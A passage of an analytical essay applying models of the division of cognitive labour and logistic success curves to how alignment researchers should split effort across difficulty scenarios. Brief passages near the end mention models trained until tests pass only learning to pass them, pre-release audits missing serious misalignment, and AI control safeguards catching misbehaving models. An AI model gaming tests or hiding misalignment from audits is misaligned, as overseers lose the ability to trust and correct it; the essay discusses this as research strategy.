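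Any smooth returns curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a donor who can pay for one researcher in a field of a hundred will barely change the marginal returns. That donor should usually put all the money into the best option, even if the field as a whole should divide its resources. Splitting one salary 75–20 between worlds would be probability matching on a small scale.

### Returns that reach a ceiling

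A logarithmic curve eventually exceeds 1, which a probability cannot do. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher (1990) used curves that level off. He imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of the same molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. They agree that any given chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so they all choose that method, but in his story only model-building would have worked.

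He gave each method the return curve:

P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

The ceiling, p, is the chance of success with unlimited workers. How quickly a method approaches that ceiling as workers are added depends on k, which is unrelated to tractability in the earlier formula. A method gets halfway to its ceiling with about 14 workers at k = 0.05 and about 35 at k = 0.02.

To apply this to difficulty scenarios, let p be the credence in a world multiplied by the chance that unlimited effort would succeed there. If that chance is one, the ceilings are 0.75 and 0.20. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that his two methods could not both succeed, and acknowledged that this was a substantial assumption. It fits difficulty scenarios better than chemistry, since at most one scenario is real, but it requires that work for one world be useless in the other.

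With N workers in total and n of them on the first method, the two slopes are equal when:

p₁ × e^(−kn) = p₂ × e^(−k(N − n))

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives Kitcher's optimum:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

In our example with 100 researchers, ln p₁ − ln p₂ is about 1.32. The hard world should get 63 researchers at k = 0.05 and 83 at k = 0.02. At k = 0.01 the formula gives more than 100, so everyone should work on the hard world. Dividing the workforce is best only if kN exceeds ln p₁ − ln p₂, which is more likely when the workforce is large, the methods respond quickly, or the ceilings are close together.

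The proportional figure of 79 is right only when k is about 0.023. As k or N grows, the best division approaches half and half, whatever the credences, because both worlds then have so many researchers that the likelier one is almost at its ceiling and gains little from more.

#### When one world responds more slowly

Both worlds had the same k in those examples. Kitcher allowed for methods that respond at different speeds, which seems closer to alignment, where a few people may quickly improve existing training methods, while a new theory takes many people a long time. Let k be 0.005 in the hard world and 0.05 in the easy one, and keep the ceilings at 0.75 and 0.20.

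The first researcher in the hard world adds about 0.75 × 0.005, or 0.004. The first in the easy world adds about 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.010. Everyone should therefore go to the easy world until the next researcher there would add only as much as the first in the hard world, which happens at about 20 people.

| Size of field | Researchers in hard world | Hard world's share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% |
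| 30 | 9 | 31% |
| 50 | 28 | 55% |
| 100 | 73 | 73% |
| 200 | 164 | 82% |

The credences and return curves are the same in every row, but the best division changes with the size of the field. At 30 people, the field should put less than a third of its effort into a world with 75% credence, and above roughly 150 it should put in more than the proportional rule recommends. Two people who agree about everything else may therefore recommend different shares because one has today's field in mind and the other a larger future one.

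Newcomers to a growing field also should not split in the same proportions as its existing members. If this field grows from 20 people to 100, then 73 of the 80 newcomers should go to the hard world.

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, found the same pattern in a simulation of scientists choosing between two projects that differed only in difficulty. In small groups, everyone chose the easier project. In larger groups, a minority chose the harder one, and eventually a majority did.

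Following the proportional rule would reduce the chance of success much more in a field of 30 people than in a field of 100. With 30 people, the rule would put 24 in the hard world instead of the best number, 9, and the overall chance of success would be 13.7% instead of 16.3%, a loss of about a sixth. With 100 people, it would put 79 in the hard world instead of 73, which lowers the chance by only about 0.3 percentage points. The return is nearly flat around the best division, so an error this small is not worth arguing about.

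### Critical mass

Every curve so far is steepest at the start. Kitcher thought this might be quite unrealistic, because progress may be slow until a method has a critical mass of workers. He therefore also used an S-shaped curve. If M is the number of workers needed to reach the ceiling, then for n below M:

P(n) = p × (3(n/M)² − 2(n/M)³)

Suppose the hard world reaches its ceiling of 0.75 at 40 workers. The first two researchers together add about 0.005 to the chance of success, or about 0.003 each on average. The first twenty together add 0.375, or about 0.019 each on average. The twenty-first adds 0.028, around twenty times as much as the first. Up to the midpoint of the curve, each new researcher adds more than the one before because others are already there, whereas researchers usually add more in a neglected area. Scalable oversight would have a curve like this if, as suggested earlier,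 it needs years of routine engineering.

Suppose all 20 people in a field work on the easy world, with the same easy-world curve as before. Their chance of success is about 12.6%. Moving one person to the hard world lowers the easy world's contribution to that chance by about 0.38 percentage points and raises the hard world's by 0.14, so the overall chance falls. Moving two people also lowers it slightly, and moving three leaves it roughly unchanged. If all 20 move, it rises to 37.5%.

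The original division passes the marginal test because no single move improves it, but it is only a third as good as the best division. Equal marginal returns guarantee the best division when the curves flatten from the start, but when they are S-shaped, we also have to compare whole divisions.

Marginal reasoning still works if the unit is the size of the actual decision. A funder who can set up a team of twenty should compare what twenty people would add in the hard world with what they would add elsewhere. The problem is harder for someone deciding alone, because the value of moving depends on who else will follow. They may reasonably stay where they are while believing that the field as a whole should move.

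The need for a critical mass also weakens the case for having someone work on every serious possibility. In this example, two people in the hard world raise the chance of success by only half a percentage point, less than the same two people were adding in the easy world. If the field can't assemble a team large enough to be useful on a possibility, it may do better to assign no one to it. Under logarithmic returns, assigning no one is never best, because the curve is extremely steep when effort is close to zero.

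If both worlds have S-shaped curves, the best division depends on how many of the ceilings the field has enough people to reach. With 100 people and M = 40 in each world, any split that puts 40 to 60 people in the hard world reaches both ceilings, for a total chance of 95%. A 79–21 split puts 39 more people in the hard world than it can use and gives the easy world about half the people it needs, which lowers the chance to 86%. If M is 80, the field can reach only one ceiling. The best division is then about 75 people in the hard world and 25 in the easy one, because the last few people needed to reach the hard world's ceiling add more in the easy world. Once M reaches 100, everyone should work on the hard world.

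### Whether researchers reach the best division unaided

Nobody assigns alignment researchers to worlds, so even if a best division exists, the field may not reach it. Kitcher worried mainly that sensible individual choices can add up to a poor division. A scientist who wants to be right will naturally choose the method most likely to work. If every scientist does this, they all choose the same method, even though the community would be more likely to succeed if some of them worked on the other method.

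Kitcher gave historical examples of people whose apparently unreasonable choices may have served their field. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical arguments seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. He thinks it was better for geology that they did, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

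Kitcher objects to defining a rational scientist as someone who chooses whatever is best for the community. He argues that this hides the issue, because such a person is an altruist who may have to spend a career on an approach they consider inferior. Similarly, an alignment researcher might think alignment is probably hard but work on methods for the easy case because enough others are preparing for the hard one. That may well be the right choice, though colleagues could mistake it for optimism.

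#### Researchers who want credit

Kitcher then asked what would happen if scientists cared only about winning a prize. Suppose that when a method succeeds, every scientist using it is equally likely to get the prize. Each scientist's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of scientists using it, so a crowded method becomes unattractive even if it is likely to work. Scientists switch until both methods give each of them the same chance of winning.

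When methods respond quickly to effort, both are close to their ceilings, and this process settles near:

n = p₁N ÷ (p₁ + p₂)

With ceilings of 0.75 and 0.20, that is 79 people out of 100, the same as the credence-weighted division. Prize-seekers arrive at it by equalising the average return per person (0.75 ÷ 79 and 0.20 ÷ 21), whereas the best division equalises marginal returns. A field may therefore match its credences because its members compete for credit, even if no one judged that division to be best.

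The two divisions can still be about equally good. At k = 0.3, Kitcher's formula puts the best number of people in the hard world at 52, well below 79, but both divisions bring the total chance within a twentieth of a percentage point of the 95% ceiling because both put enough people in each world. Kitcher argued that selfish scientists can do better than high-minded ones who all crowd into the most promising method.

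Competition for credit doesn't solve the problem of critical mass. If everyone uses one method and the other needs many workers to be viable, a researcher who switches alone has almost no chance of the prize. The larger the community, the more likely it is to get stuck on one method. Kitcher's remedy was for people to switch in groups, as when the director of a laboratory changes direction and the graduate students have to follow. In the example of 20 people above, too, moving one researcher makes things worse, but moving a whole team makes them much better.

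The philosopher Michael Strevens built on this in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) to explain why science gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He treats a reward system as a way to divide resources among research programmes. As Muldoon and Weisberg describe his argument, one alternative, which he calls Marge, rewards scientists according to how much they add to their own project's chance of success. Strevens argues that the priority rule comes closer to the best division than Marge does, because it draws more people to the project with the higher maximum chance of success.

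That advantage may not carry over to difficulty scenarios. When two projects have the same goal and both might succeed, a second success adds nothing, so the community has reason to favour the stronger project more than marginal contributions alone would justify. But at most one difficulty scenario is real, so successes in different scenarios never duplicate each other. Rewarding marginal contributions would then give individuals the right incentive, at least where returns diminish from the start.

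#### Researchers who cannot see the curves

Kitcher and Strevens assume that scientists know how many others are working on each project and how each project responds to more people. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt both assumptions. They tested the first by placing 500 simulated scientists at random on a 35-by-35 surface, where distance represented how well people communicate. Each scientist could see only the choices of others within a set radius, and chose the project where their own work seemed to add the most. The best division would have put more than half of the scientists on the harder project.

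At a radius of about 24 units, everyone could see everyone else, and the scientists divided themselves well. At 12 units or less, most of them chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody chose the harder one. The easier project was already crowded, but scientists who could see only a few of its workers thought it still needed help.

In the second test, scientists disagreed about how easy each project was, though their estimates were right on average. The true values were 0.02 for the harder project and 0.03 for the easier one. About 1% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project when individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.005, and about 7% did when the standard deviation was 0.02. Doubling the easier project's true value to 0.06 raised the 7% figure to nearly 12%. The error was always towards the easier project with 500 scientists, but with only 50, about 17% were misallocated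 towards the harder one even at the smallest standard deviation.

In a small field, we cannot safely attribute a shortage of hard-world researchers to limited information, because the reversal shows that the same kind of disagreement can also produce too many of them. The simulations show that individual researchers may badly misjudge marginal returns even when they understand the principle and follow it carefully.

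Muldoon and Weisberg also ask what the probabilities on a return curve could mean. Research based on the phlogiston theory of combustion was never going to explain chemical reactions, however many chemists joined in, so its true chance of success was zero. A probability between zero and one must then describe how someone is willing to bet, which will vary from person to person. This is also true of return curves for hard-world agendas. A person can still use their own curves to decide where to work or what to fund, but can't assume their colleagues would draw the same ones.

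Sharing more information is only a partial remedy. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) describes simulations by Zollman of ten scientists who test competing hypotheses and share their results. Groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist heard only from two neighbours, found the truth more often than groups where everyone shared with everyone, though the fully connected groups were about five times faster when they did find it. A field in which everyone knows what everyone else thinks may settle too early on one view of how hard alignment is.

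Before that, *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) proposed a different model, in which scientists explore a landscape they can't see in advance. Each location is a research approach, and its height represents how significant the results would be. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have tried, while "mavericks" avoid them. Mavericks were far better than followers at finding the landscape's two peaks, and adding some mavericks to a population of followers seemed to make the followers more productive too.

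Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, traced much of this to errors in the code. Because the program used "greater than or equal to" where it needed "greater than", followers on flat ground stepped back and forth between two locations indefinitely. The independent baseline scientists stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. They took an average of 6,075 steps to find both peaks, while scientists who wandered at random until they reached a slope took 249.

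With the error corrected, 100 followers explored 23% of the significant area on their own and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks made their own discoveries but did not help the followers. Alexander and colleagues found that in more rugged landscapes, dividing labour helps only under particular conditions, which scientists may be unable to check. Thoma's *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (2015) also criticises the original model's assumptions, but presents an alternative in which followers and mavericks benefit from each other, with one restriction.

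This dispute is mostly about whether scientists should use different strategies for choosing their work. Alexander and colleagues call this cognitive diversity and distinguish it from coordination, where people work on different things even if they all choose in the same way. Dividing researchers among difficulty scenarios is coordination. The case for it depends on diminishing returns within each scenario, so it holds even if mavericks do not help followers.

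## Aiming at worlds where effort changes the outcome

Few researchers can draw a return curve for each world, but many can say roughly how likely alignment is to succeed in it. One rule of thumb, based only on that estimate, is to prepare for worlds where the outcome is still open and leave aside those that are almost safe or almost hopeless. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives the argument for this rule in a few sentences of *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), as one of six reasons people have for assuming the worst.

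### Why the middle of the curve matters most

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. In any one world, the chance of success is a logistic function of the progress researchers make minus the difficulty of the problem.
2. A logistic function is steepest where the chance of success is 50%.
3. Each available project would add about the same amount of progress in the world it is meant for.
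4. The worlds are about equally likely, and success is worth about the same in each.

A researcher should therefore pick the project that helps in the 50% world. Shlegeris states the first two premises, leaves the others implicit, and says only that this is "probably" the right choice.

With progress x and difficulty d, the logistic function is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(x − d)))

A threshold model gives one reason to expect this shape. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the field's research exceeds a threshold, d, and nobody can predict that quality exactly. If the possible quality follows a logistic distribution centred on x (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one), this formula gives the chance of passing the threshold.

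Each unit of progress multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, in every world. The resulting gain in probability depends on that world's starting probability, P. For a small step, the gain per unit of progress is the slope, P(1 − P).

| Chance of success | Slope | Credence needed to match a 50% world |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | The same |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 1.2 times as much |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 times |
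| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 times |
| 5% or 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 times |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 25 times |

A nearly hopeless world therefore needs about 25 times the credence of an open one for a unit of progress to be worth as much in it. In the running example, the hard world has 75% credence and the easy one 20%, a ratio of only 3.75. If the chance of success is 1% in the hard world and 50% in the easy one, a unit of progress is worth 0.75 × 0.0099, or about 0.007, in the hard world and 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.05, in the easy one. The two values would be equal if the easy world had only about 3% credence.

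The rule is much less useful for worlds that are merely difficult. If the chance of success in the hard world is 10% instead of 1%, a unit of progress there is worth 0.068, and the hard world becomes the better target. The better target changes at about 7%, and probably no one can tell a 1% world from a 7% one. The figure of 25 also depends on the exact curve, and would be about 15 if the quality of research followed a normal distribution instead.

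#### Optimists and pessimists

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist have opposite credences in three worlds. The figures are invented, and "return" means credence × slope.

| Chance of success in the world | Optimist's credence | Optimist's return | Pessimist's credence | Pessimist's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 0.0079 | 5% | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.0375 | 15% | 0.0375 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0005 | 80% | 0.0079 |

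The optimist and the pessimist should both aim their work at the 50% world, which offers each of them nearly five times the return of the world they think most likely. This world is worse than the optimist expects but better than the pessimist expects.

Shlegeris draws the same conclusion. Many prominent alignment researchers put their P(doom), the field's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, well below 50%, and he thinks this is basically why they often study surprisingly bad scenarios. By his reasoning, people whose P(doom) is above 50% should study surprisingly good ones. A comment under his essay suggests that someone who expects failure might, for example, assume they were wrong to doubt "natural abstractions", the hypothesis that different minds tend to form the same basic concepts. If it is true, people may find it easier to direct an AI toward what they mean.

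A person's overall P(doom) doesn't determine where they should work, because the slope has to be calculated separately for each world. Someone at 50% overall might think success has a 50% chance in every world, in which case the slope is 0.25 everywhere. Or they might split their credence evenly between a world where success is certain and one where it is impossible, in which case the slope is zero in both. Someone with a 1% overall chance of success might see a 1% chance in every world, which leaves no better world to aim at. But if they have 98% credence in worlds where success is impossible and 2% in a world where it has a 50% chance, their work only has value in the second kind of world.

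### Projects at the bottom of the curve

Shlegeris credits the point about pessimists to MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky. One character, Amber, has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. She worries that somebody will trick the drones into handing over money. The project's head, Mr. Topaz, answers that of course his team won't program them to give money to just anyone. Amber asks a security expert, Coral, to give Topaz a few tips, arguing that raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

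Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds of failure are 1,000,000 to 1, some very tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success rounds to 0.0% before and after. She would see the point of helping a project that started with a 15% chance of success. The same fivefold improvement would raise that chance to about 47%, a gain roughly 80,000 times as large.

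Coral is comparing projects when she tells Amber that the customers need drones from a project with a different leader. Alignment researchers can't switch to an easier world in that way, and can only choose which world to prepare for. Coral also has specific grounds for her estimate, namely that Topaz imagines his system working but never failing, and that nobody can add security to a finished product. Anyone who claims that alignment is in the same position needs equally specific grounds.

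Holden Karnofsky argued in 2023 that alignment is not in that position. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He thought that AI of roughly human ability might be easy to align, and that developers already had ideas that could work with some luck, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous. He considered each of the main arguments for near-certain failure less than 50% likely to be right. He admitted that many people would find his picture vague and wishful. Part of his case has since weakened, because he took comfort in how little reinforcement learning went into the leading models of the time, and developers now use far more of it. But his main claim depends only on reasonable doubt about the arguments for doom, and the slope at a 10% chance of success is already nine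 times the slope at 1%.

Karnofsky contrasted his view with a common one on which only a miracle can help, so almost nothing matters except buying time and finding brilliant people. The logistic curve gives that attitude some support. Its slope measures only the effect of small steps, and below the midpoint each unit of progress adds more than the one before, as with critical mass. Going from a 1% to a 50% chance of success takes about 4.6 units of progress and adds 49 percentage points, the same gain as 4.6 units would bring in a world that starts at 50%. Twice as much progress would take the nearly hopeless world from 1% to 99%, while the 50% world has only 50 points left to gain. So people choosing among ordinary projects have good reason to avoid nearly hopeless worlds, but someone with a real chance of a breakthrough may not.

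### Agreeing on progress and disagreeing on its value

When progress is measured in log odds, each unit multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever they were to begin with. People who disagree widely about the danger can therefore agree on how much a piece of research achieved. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, gave this as a reason for using log odds. He imagined an incredible success in understanding what an AI model knows that also suggested approaches to other theoretical problems. It might lower his estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%.

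In odds, Christiano's risk would fall from 1:4 to 1:9, a factor of 2.25, and Yudkowsky's from 99:1 to 49:1, a factor of 2.02. If each halving of the odds of disaster counts as one bit, that is 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky. They would be crediting the research with nearly the same progress, although Christiano's risk would fall by ten percentage points and Yudkowsky's by one.

Another participant in the discussion compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark. If two people learn that the first digit is 3, they can agree that this rules out nine tenths of the combinations, even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten.

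A pessimist who calls a result nearly worthless may therefore mean either that it made no progress or that progress hardly matters when failure is so likely. The second complaint applies to all alignment research, so it gives nobody a reason to switch projects. If every project affects the same overall odds, a 99% risk reduces the value of each by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. Shlegeris's argument supports redirecting effort only when different projects help in different worlds.

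Measuring progress in log odds can't settle every dispute of this kind. An experiment on today's models might be worth a full bit in an intermediate world and nothing in a hard one, where its results would mislead. Two people with different credences in those worlds will then disagree about how much progress the experiment makes.

### Progress and effort

A field allocates researchers rather than progress, and the same amount of progress may take more researchers in some worlds than in others. This matters for the claim that the slope is greatest at 50%. The point came up years before Shlegeris's essay, in a discussion of the speed of AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, recommended that safety researchers concentrate on fast takeoffs, which last months or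 less. In a slow takeoff, the danger would become obvious, and society might do hundreds of times as much safety work as it had done before. Early work would therefore make up a much larger share of the total in a fast takeoff.

A reader of the Cotton-Barratt and Ord post asked whether this depended on where each scenario sits on an S-shaped success curve. Cotton-Barratt replied that position on the curve calls for only a modest adjustment. He found the S-shape plausible if effort is plotted on a logarithmic horizontal axis, in which case marginal impact is probably greater towards the left of the curve than in the middle.

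A simple curve shows why. Let x be the effort spent and d the effort that gives an even chance:

P = x² ÷ (x² + d²)

Doubling the effort always quadruples the odds of success, so against the logarithm of effort this is an exact logistic curve. Against effort itself, the slope is:

(2 ÷ x) × P(1 − P)

The factor 2 ÷ x is larger when people have done little work, so the curve is now steepest at P = 25%, where effort has reached about 58% of d. The slope there is 0.65/d, compared with 0.5/d at P = 50%. The two ends of the curve no longer have the same slope. At P = 1% it is 0.2/d, nearly a third of the maximum, while at P = 99% it is only 0.002/d.

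A world with a 25% chance of success doesn't always beat one with a 50% chance, because the calculation follows a single problem as effort on it grows. If two worlds differ in difficulty but have received equal effort, the factor 2 ÷ x is the same for both, and the 50% world is again the better choice. The correction favours a hard world only if less effort has gone into that world. It is the neglectedness term from the earlier formula, which Shlegeris's version leaves out because it measures progress instead of effort. Fast and slow takeoffs differ in how much effort they receive.

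The exponent 2 is an assumption about how well people know the difficulty. For any exponent a above 1, the steepest point is at P = (a − 1) ÷ (2a).

| Exponent | Steepest point | Effort needed to go from 10% to 90% | Probability that difficulty lies within the central tenfold range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the start | 81 times as much | 52% |
| 2 | P = 25% | 9 times | 82% |
| 4 | P = 37.5% | 3 times | 98% |

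The peak approaches 50% only for people who think they know the required effort quite precisely. Cotton-Barratt similarly replied that believing in an S-shape on an ordinary scale takes a very good understanding of the problem and justified confidence in that understanding. His earlier test for deep ignorance, that no tenfold range of difficulty holds more than about 30% of the probability, implies an exponent of about 0.5. With that exponent, the curve is steepest at the very start, so the middle has no special advantage.

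### Crowding, tractability and the value of success

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, liked Shlegeris's illustration but replied that worlds with a 50% risk aren't necessarily the best ones to work on. If everyone else is working on those and nobody is working on worlds with a 90% risk, the next person should probably choose the 90% worlds. He also thought that 10% worlds might be more tractable than 50% worlds, which would make them the better choice if the two were equally neglected.

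Both replies fit into one expression for the return in a world:

credence × P(1 − P) × progress per extra researcher

Suppose that progress grows with the logarithm of effort, so that the last factor is inversely proportional to the effort already spent. At equal credence and tractability, additional effort is then worth more in a world with a 90% risk than in one with a 50% risk if the 90% world has received less than 36% as much effort. For a world with a 99% risk, the threshold falls to 4%. Steinhardt's point about tractability depends on a similarly modest gap, because additional effort is worth more in a 10% world than in a 50% world if each researcher makes 2.8 times as much progress in the 10% world.

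The rule is therefore weak for worlds with between a 10% and a 90% chance of success, where guesses about crowding and tractability can easily reverse it. It is much stronger near the extremes, though a 25-fold disadvantage is still within the hundredfold range that Kwa allows for most solvable problems. A nearly hopeless world would need an unusual advantage, such as having almost no researchers and a promising, untried approach.

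The value of success can also differ between scenarios. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes this point about scenarios that differ in how soon AI fully automates its own research and development. It separates the probability of each scenario from its "leverage", the impact someone can expect to have if that scenario is the real one. It shows that a higher risk of takeover does not by itself determine leverage, although people sometimes cite that risk, along with neglectedness, as a reason to give the shortest timelines the most attention.

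Forethought roughly estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. Someone who could lower the takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to lower it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do more good there. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers could do this if they can start immediately, but thinks that funders probably couldn't, because they need time to spend large sums well.

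A difference of 30–50% could change the choice between a 50% world and a 30% one, but it would matter little next to a 25-fold difference in slope. It also isn't clear that the difficulty of alignment affects the value of success the way timelines do.

### Preparing for a world without believing in it

A pessimist can work on the assumption that alignment is easier than it looks without engaging in wishful thinking, which would mean raising their credence in the easier world. The pessimist in the table keeps that credence at 15% and works on the easier world because the return is higher. Mary Phuong, whose suggestion Shlegeris reports, separates the question of when to believe that things will go badly from that of when to focus effort on worlds where they do.

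If someone objects that a scenario is far-fetched, a researcher who predicts it has to defend its probability, for instance by arguing that a misaligned AI will search for exactly the rare action its overseers missed. A researcher who is only preparing for the scenario can agree that it is unlikely and reply that their work would make the most difference there. Other researchers assume the worst case because a solution to it should also work in milder cases, so they don't need it to be likely either.

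People still need to use their actual credences for every other decision. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it may be reasonable to assume a fast takeoff when doing technical safety work, but call this a mistake when setting strategy, because strategic choices can make a fast takeoff more or less likely. The same goes for difficulty. The pessimist may work full-time on methods for the 50% world, but if a company asks whether to release a powerful system, the answer should reflect their 80% credence in a world where success has a 1% chance.

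Preparing for a better world also becomes less useful with each assumption that world requires. Suppose a pessimist sees a 50% chance of success if a favourable assumption holds and a 1% chance if it doesn't. With 30% credence in that assumption, the return is 0.075 in the better world and 0.007 in the worse one. If the better world requires two such independent assumptions, credence in it falls to 9% and its return to 0.023, which is still higher than the worse world's 0.009. With three, credence falls to 2.7% and the return to 0.007, while the worse world's return is 0.010, so it is better to prepare for the worse world.

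## Shared results, learning and deadlines

The calculations so far assume that research helps only in the world it is aimed at, that credences never change, that a year of work counts the same whenever it happens, and that people do all the work. None of these assumptions is quite true of alignment research, and dropping them can shift the calculated allocation toward or away from the hard world.

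### Research that helps in several worlds

If research would help in more than one world, its return is a sum with a term for each:

return = sum over worlds of (credence × value of success × extra chance of success there)

AI control suits a world where alignment is moderately difficult. But its safeguards might also delay disaster in a world where alignment is hard, or expose a misbehaving model early enough to serve as a warning. Estimates of the return on control research should include these spillover benefits.

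People who study worst cases claim a much larger spillover. Shlegeris explains this claim with an analogy to cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message. Most messages have no eavesdropper, but a method that defeats this one also defeats any less capable one, so the inventors didn't need to know how common eavesdropping was. If they had found no such method, they would have learned that people need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out.

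Alignment researchers make similar assumptions without believing them. Some look for methods that would work even if AI companies and governments never coordinated, although they expect some coordination. Others assume that nobody can inspect a model's internals and look for ways to train out rare misbehaviour, because they want an alternative to inspection.

The size of this spillover depends on a person's credences. Suppose a worst-case method would work in every world. Someone with 75% credence in a hard world and 20% in an intermediate one could then raise their estimate of the return on hard-world research by at most 27% (95 ÷ 75 ≈ 1.27), while someone with 5% credence in a hard world and 95% in milder ones could raise it twentyfold.

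Both figures are upper limits, because a second solution adds nothing where a first already exists. If the intermediate world has a 60% chance of success without the new theory, only 40% of the spillover there counts, and the 27% shrinks to 11%. If the optimist expects a 90% chance of success without it in the milder worlds, the twentyfold increase shrinks to about threefold. Worst-case generality is therefore mostly a reason for optimists to support theory, since pessimists have already counted most of its value.

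#### The price of generality

Let f(x) be how well a method performs in situation x. Its performance in the worst situation can't exceed its average performance:

min f(x) ≤ average f(x)

Any method that is good enough in the worst case is therefore good enough on average, as the cryptographer argues. But the same inequality means that fewer methods are good enough in the worst case than on average, and perhaps none are.

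Steinhardt expects most worst-case assumptions to make the alignment problem impossible. He notes that machine learning usually can't solve problems under such assumptions, because no learning method predicts better than any other when averaged over every possible pattern in the data (the "no free lunch" theorem). Another participant in the discussion replied that this depends on the goal. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but a method can guarantee low regret, meaning that it does nearly as well as the best of a fixed set of strategies would have done in hindsight. The same participant hoped that building a robot that doesn't deliberately kill its owner is a more modest goal, like low regret, but admitted that nobody knows yet whether it is.

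Steinhardt is more hopeful about assumptions grounded in experiments, many of which he expects to hold until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level. He adds that many ideas carry over between worlds, as do recruits, skills and organisations. This favours problems that are tractable and relevant in any world, provided the work builds something distinct from what machine learning research would produce anyway.

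Even failed attempts at a worst-case problem can have spillovers. Steinhardt expected Redwood Research to fail if it tried to make language models fully robust to malicious inputs with the techniques then available. He still liked the project because he thought the researchers would learn interesting things. He had worked on a related competition himself, failed completely, and considered the time well spent.

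In the earlier comparison of a hard and an intermediate world, the hard world was 3.75 times as likely. If a researcher-year aimed at the intermediate world does a tenth as much for the chance of success in the hard world as it does in its own, its total return rises by about 37%. But the next researcher-year was worth about three times as much when aimed at the hard world, so the carry-over would have to be more than half to make the two equal. That would be hard to achieve, because the finished methods by definition fail in a hard world, and only the ideas, skills and organisations behind them can help.

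Spillovers can also be negative. Developers who keep training a model until no test reveals bad behaviour may make it safe if alignment is easy, but if alignment is hard, they may only teach it to pass the tests. They would then lose the failures that would have alerted them to the problem.

Larger positive spillovers make credences less important. If two agendas each helped equally in every world, the better choice would be whichever made faster progress, and choosing between them would not require an opinion about difficulty.

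### What it is worth to find out which world is real

Suppose that a hard and an easy world are equally likely, that the field has 100 researchers, and that if n of them prepare for the world that turns out to be real, the chance of success is 1 − e^(−0.02n). Dividing the researchers evenly between the two worlds is best and gives a 63% chance of success. If everyone knew which world was real and prepared for it, the chance would be 86%.

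The field could therefore assign up to half its researchers to finding the answer and be no worse off. If it took 50 researchers to find out, the other 50 could all prepare for the right world, and the chance of success would still be 63%. If it took fewer, the chance would be higher, for example 80% with 20 researchers.

The answer is worth less to someone who is already fairly sure. A person with 95% credence in one of the two worlds would put all 100 researchers there anyway, and should give up no more than about 14 of them for certainty. An unreliable answer is also worth much less, even to someone who begins at 50–50:

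| How often the answer is right | Chance of success if the answer is free | Most researchers worth spending on it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 2 |
| 70% | 66% | 8 |
| 80% | 71% | 22 |
| 90% | 78% | 39 |
| 100% | 86% | 50 |

Timing also matters. If a free and certain answer arrives halfway through the available time, and the field splits evenly until then, the chance of success is 78% instead of 86%. Reaching even 78% requires everyone to be able to switch, but many engineers could not become theorists, and many theorists could not become engineers.

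#### Why the evidence is weak

People expect good behaviour in an easy world, but they may see it in a hard one too. For example, a model might pass a safety audit 95% of the time in the easy world and 80% of the time in the hard one. A pass would raise credence in the easy world only from 50% to 54%, and adjusting the division of researchers to match would raise the chance of success by about a tenth of a percentage point. A failure would be much more informative, lowering credence in the easy world to 20%, and the adjusted division would then have a 71% chance of success. But the model would fail only one time in eight, so on average the audit would raise the chance of success by about one percentage point.

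Real audits can miss serious problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviours in question, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but says that it is still difficult to reliably find the most worrying behaviours before release. The incidents show that a clean audit can be weak evidence that a model is aligned, though they do not settle how hard alignment is.

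The problem may get worse as systems approach human ability, because a method that relies on human judgement might look successful until the systems surpass the people judging them.

#### Is measuring difficulty easier than solving alignment?

According to one forum post, researchers could still learn a lot about how difficult alignment is, perhaps much more easily than they could solve it. The post measures difficulty by an "alignment tax", defined as the number of years humanity would need to build AGI if it waited until it was more than 95% confident of safety, divided by the number it will take as things stand. Some machine-learning researchers put the tax at about 1, meaning no delay. By the post's estimate, the leading AI companies put it between 1.1 and 1.5, and many researchers at places like MIRI put it at 2 or more.

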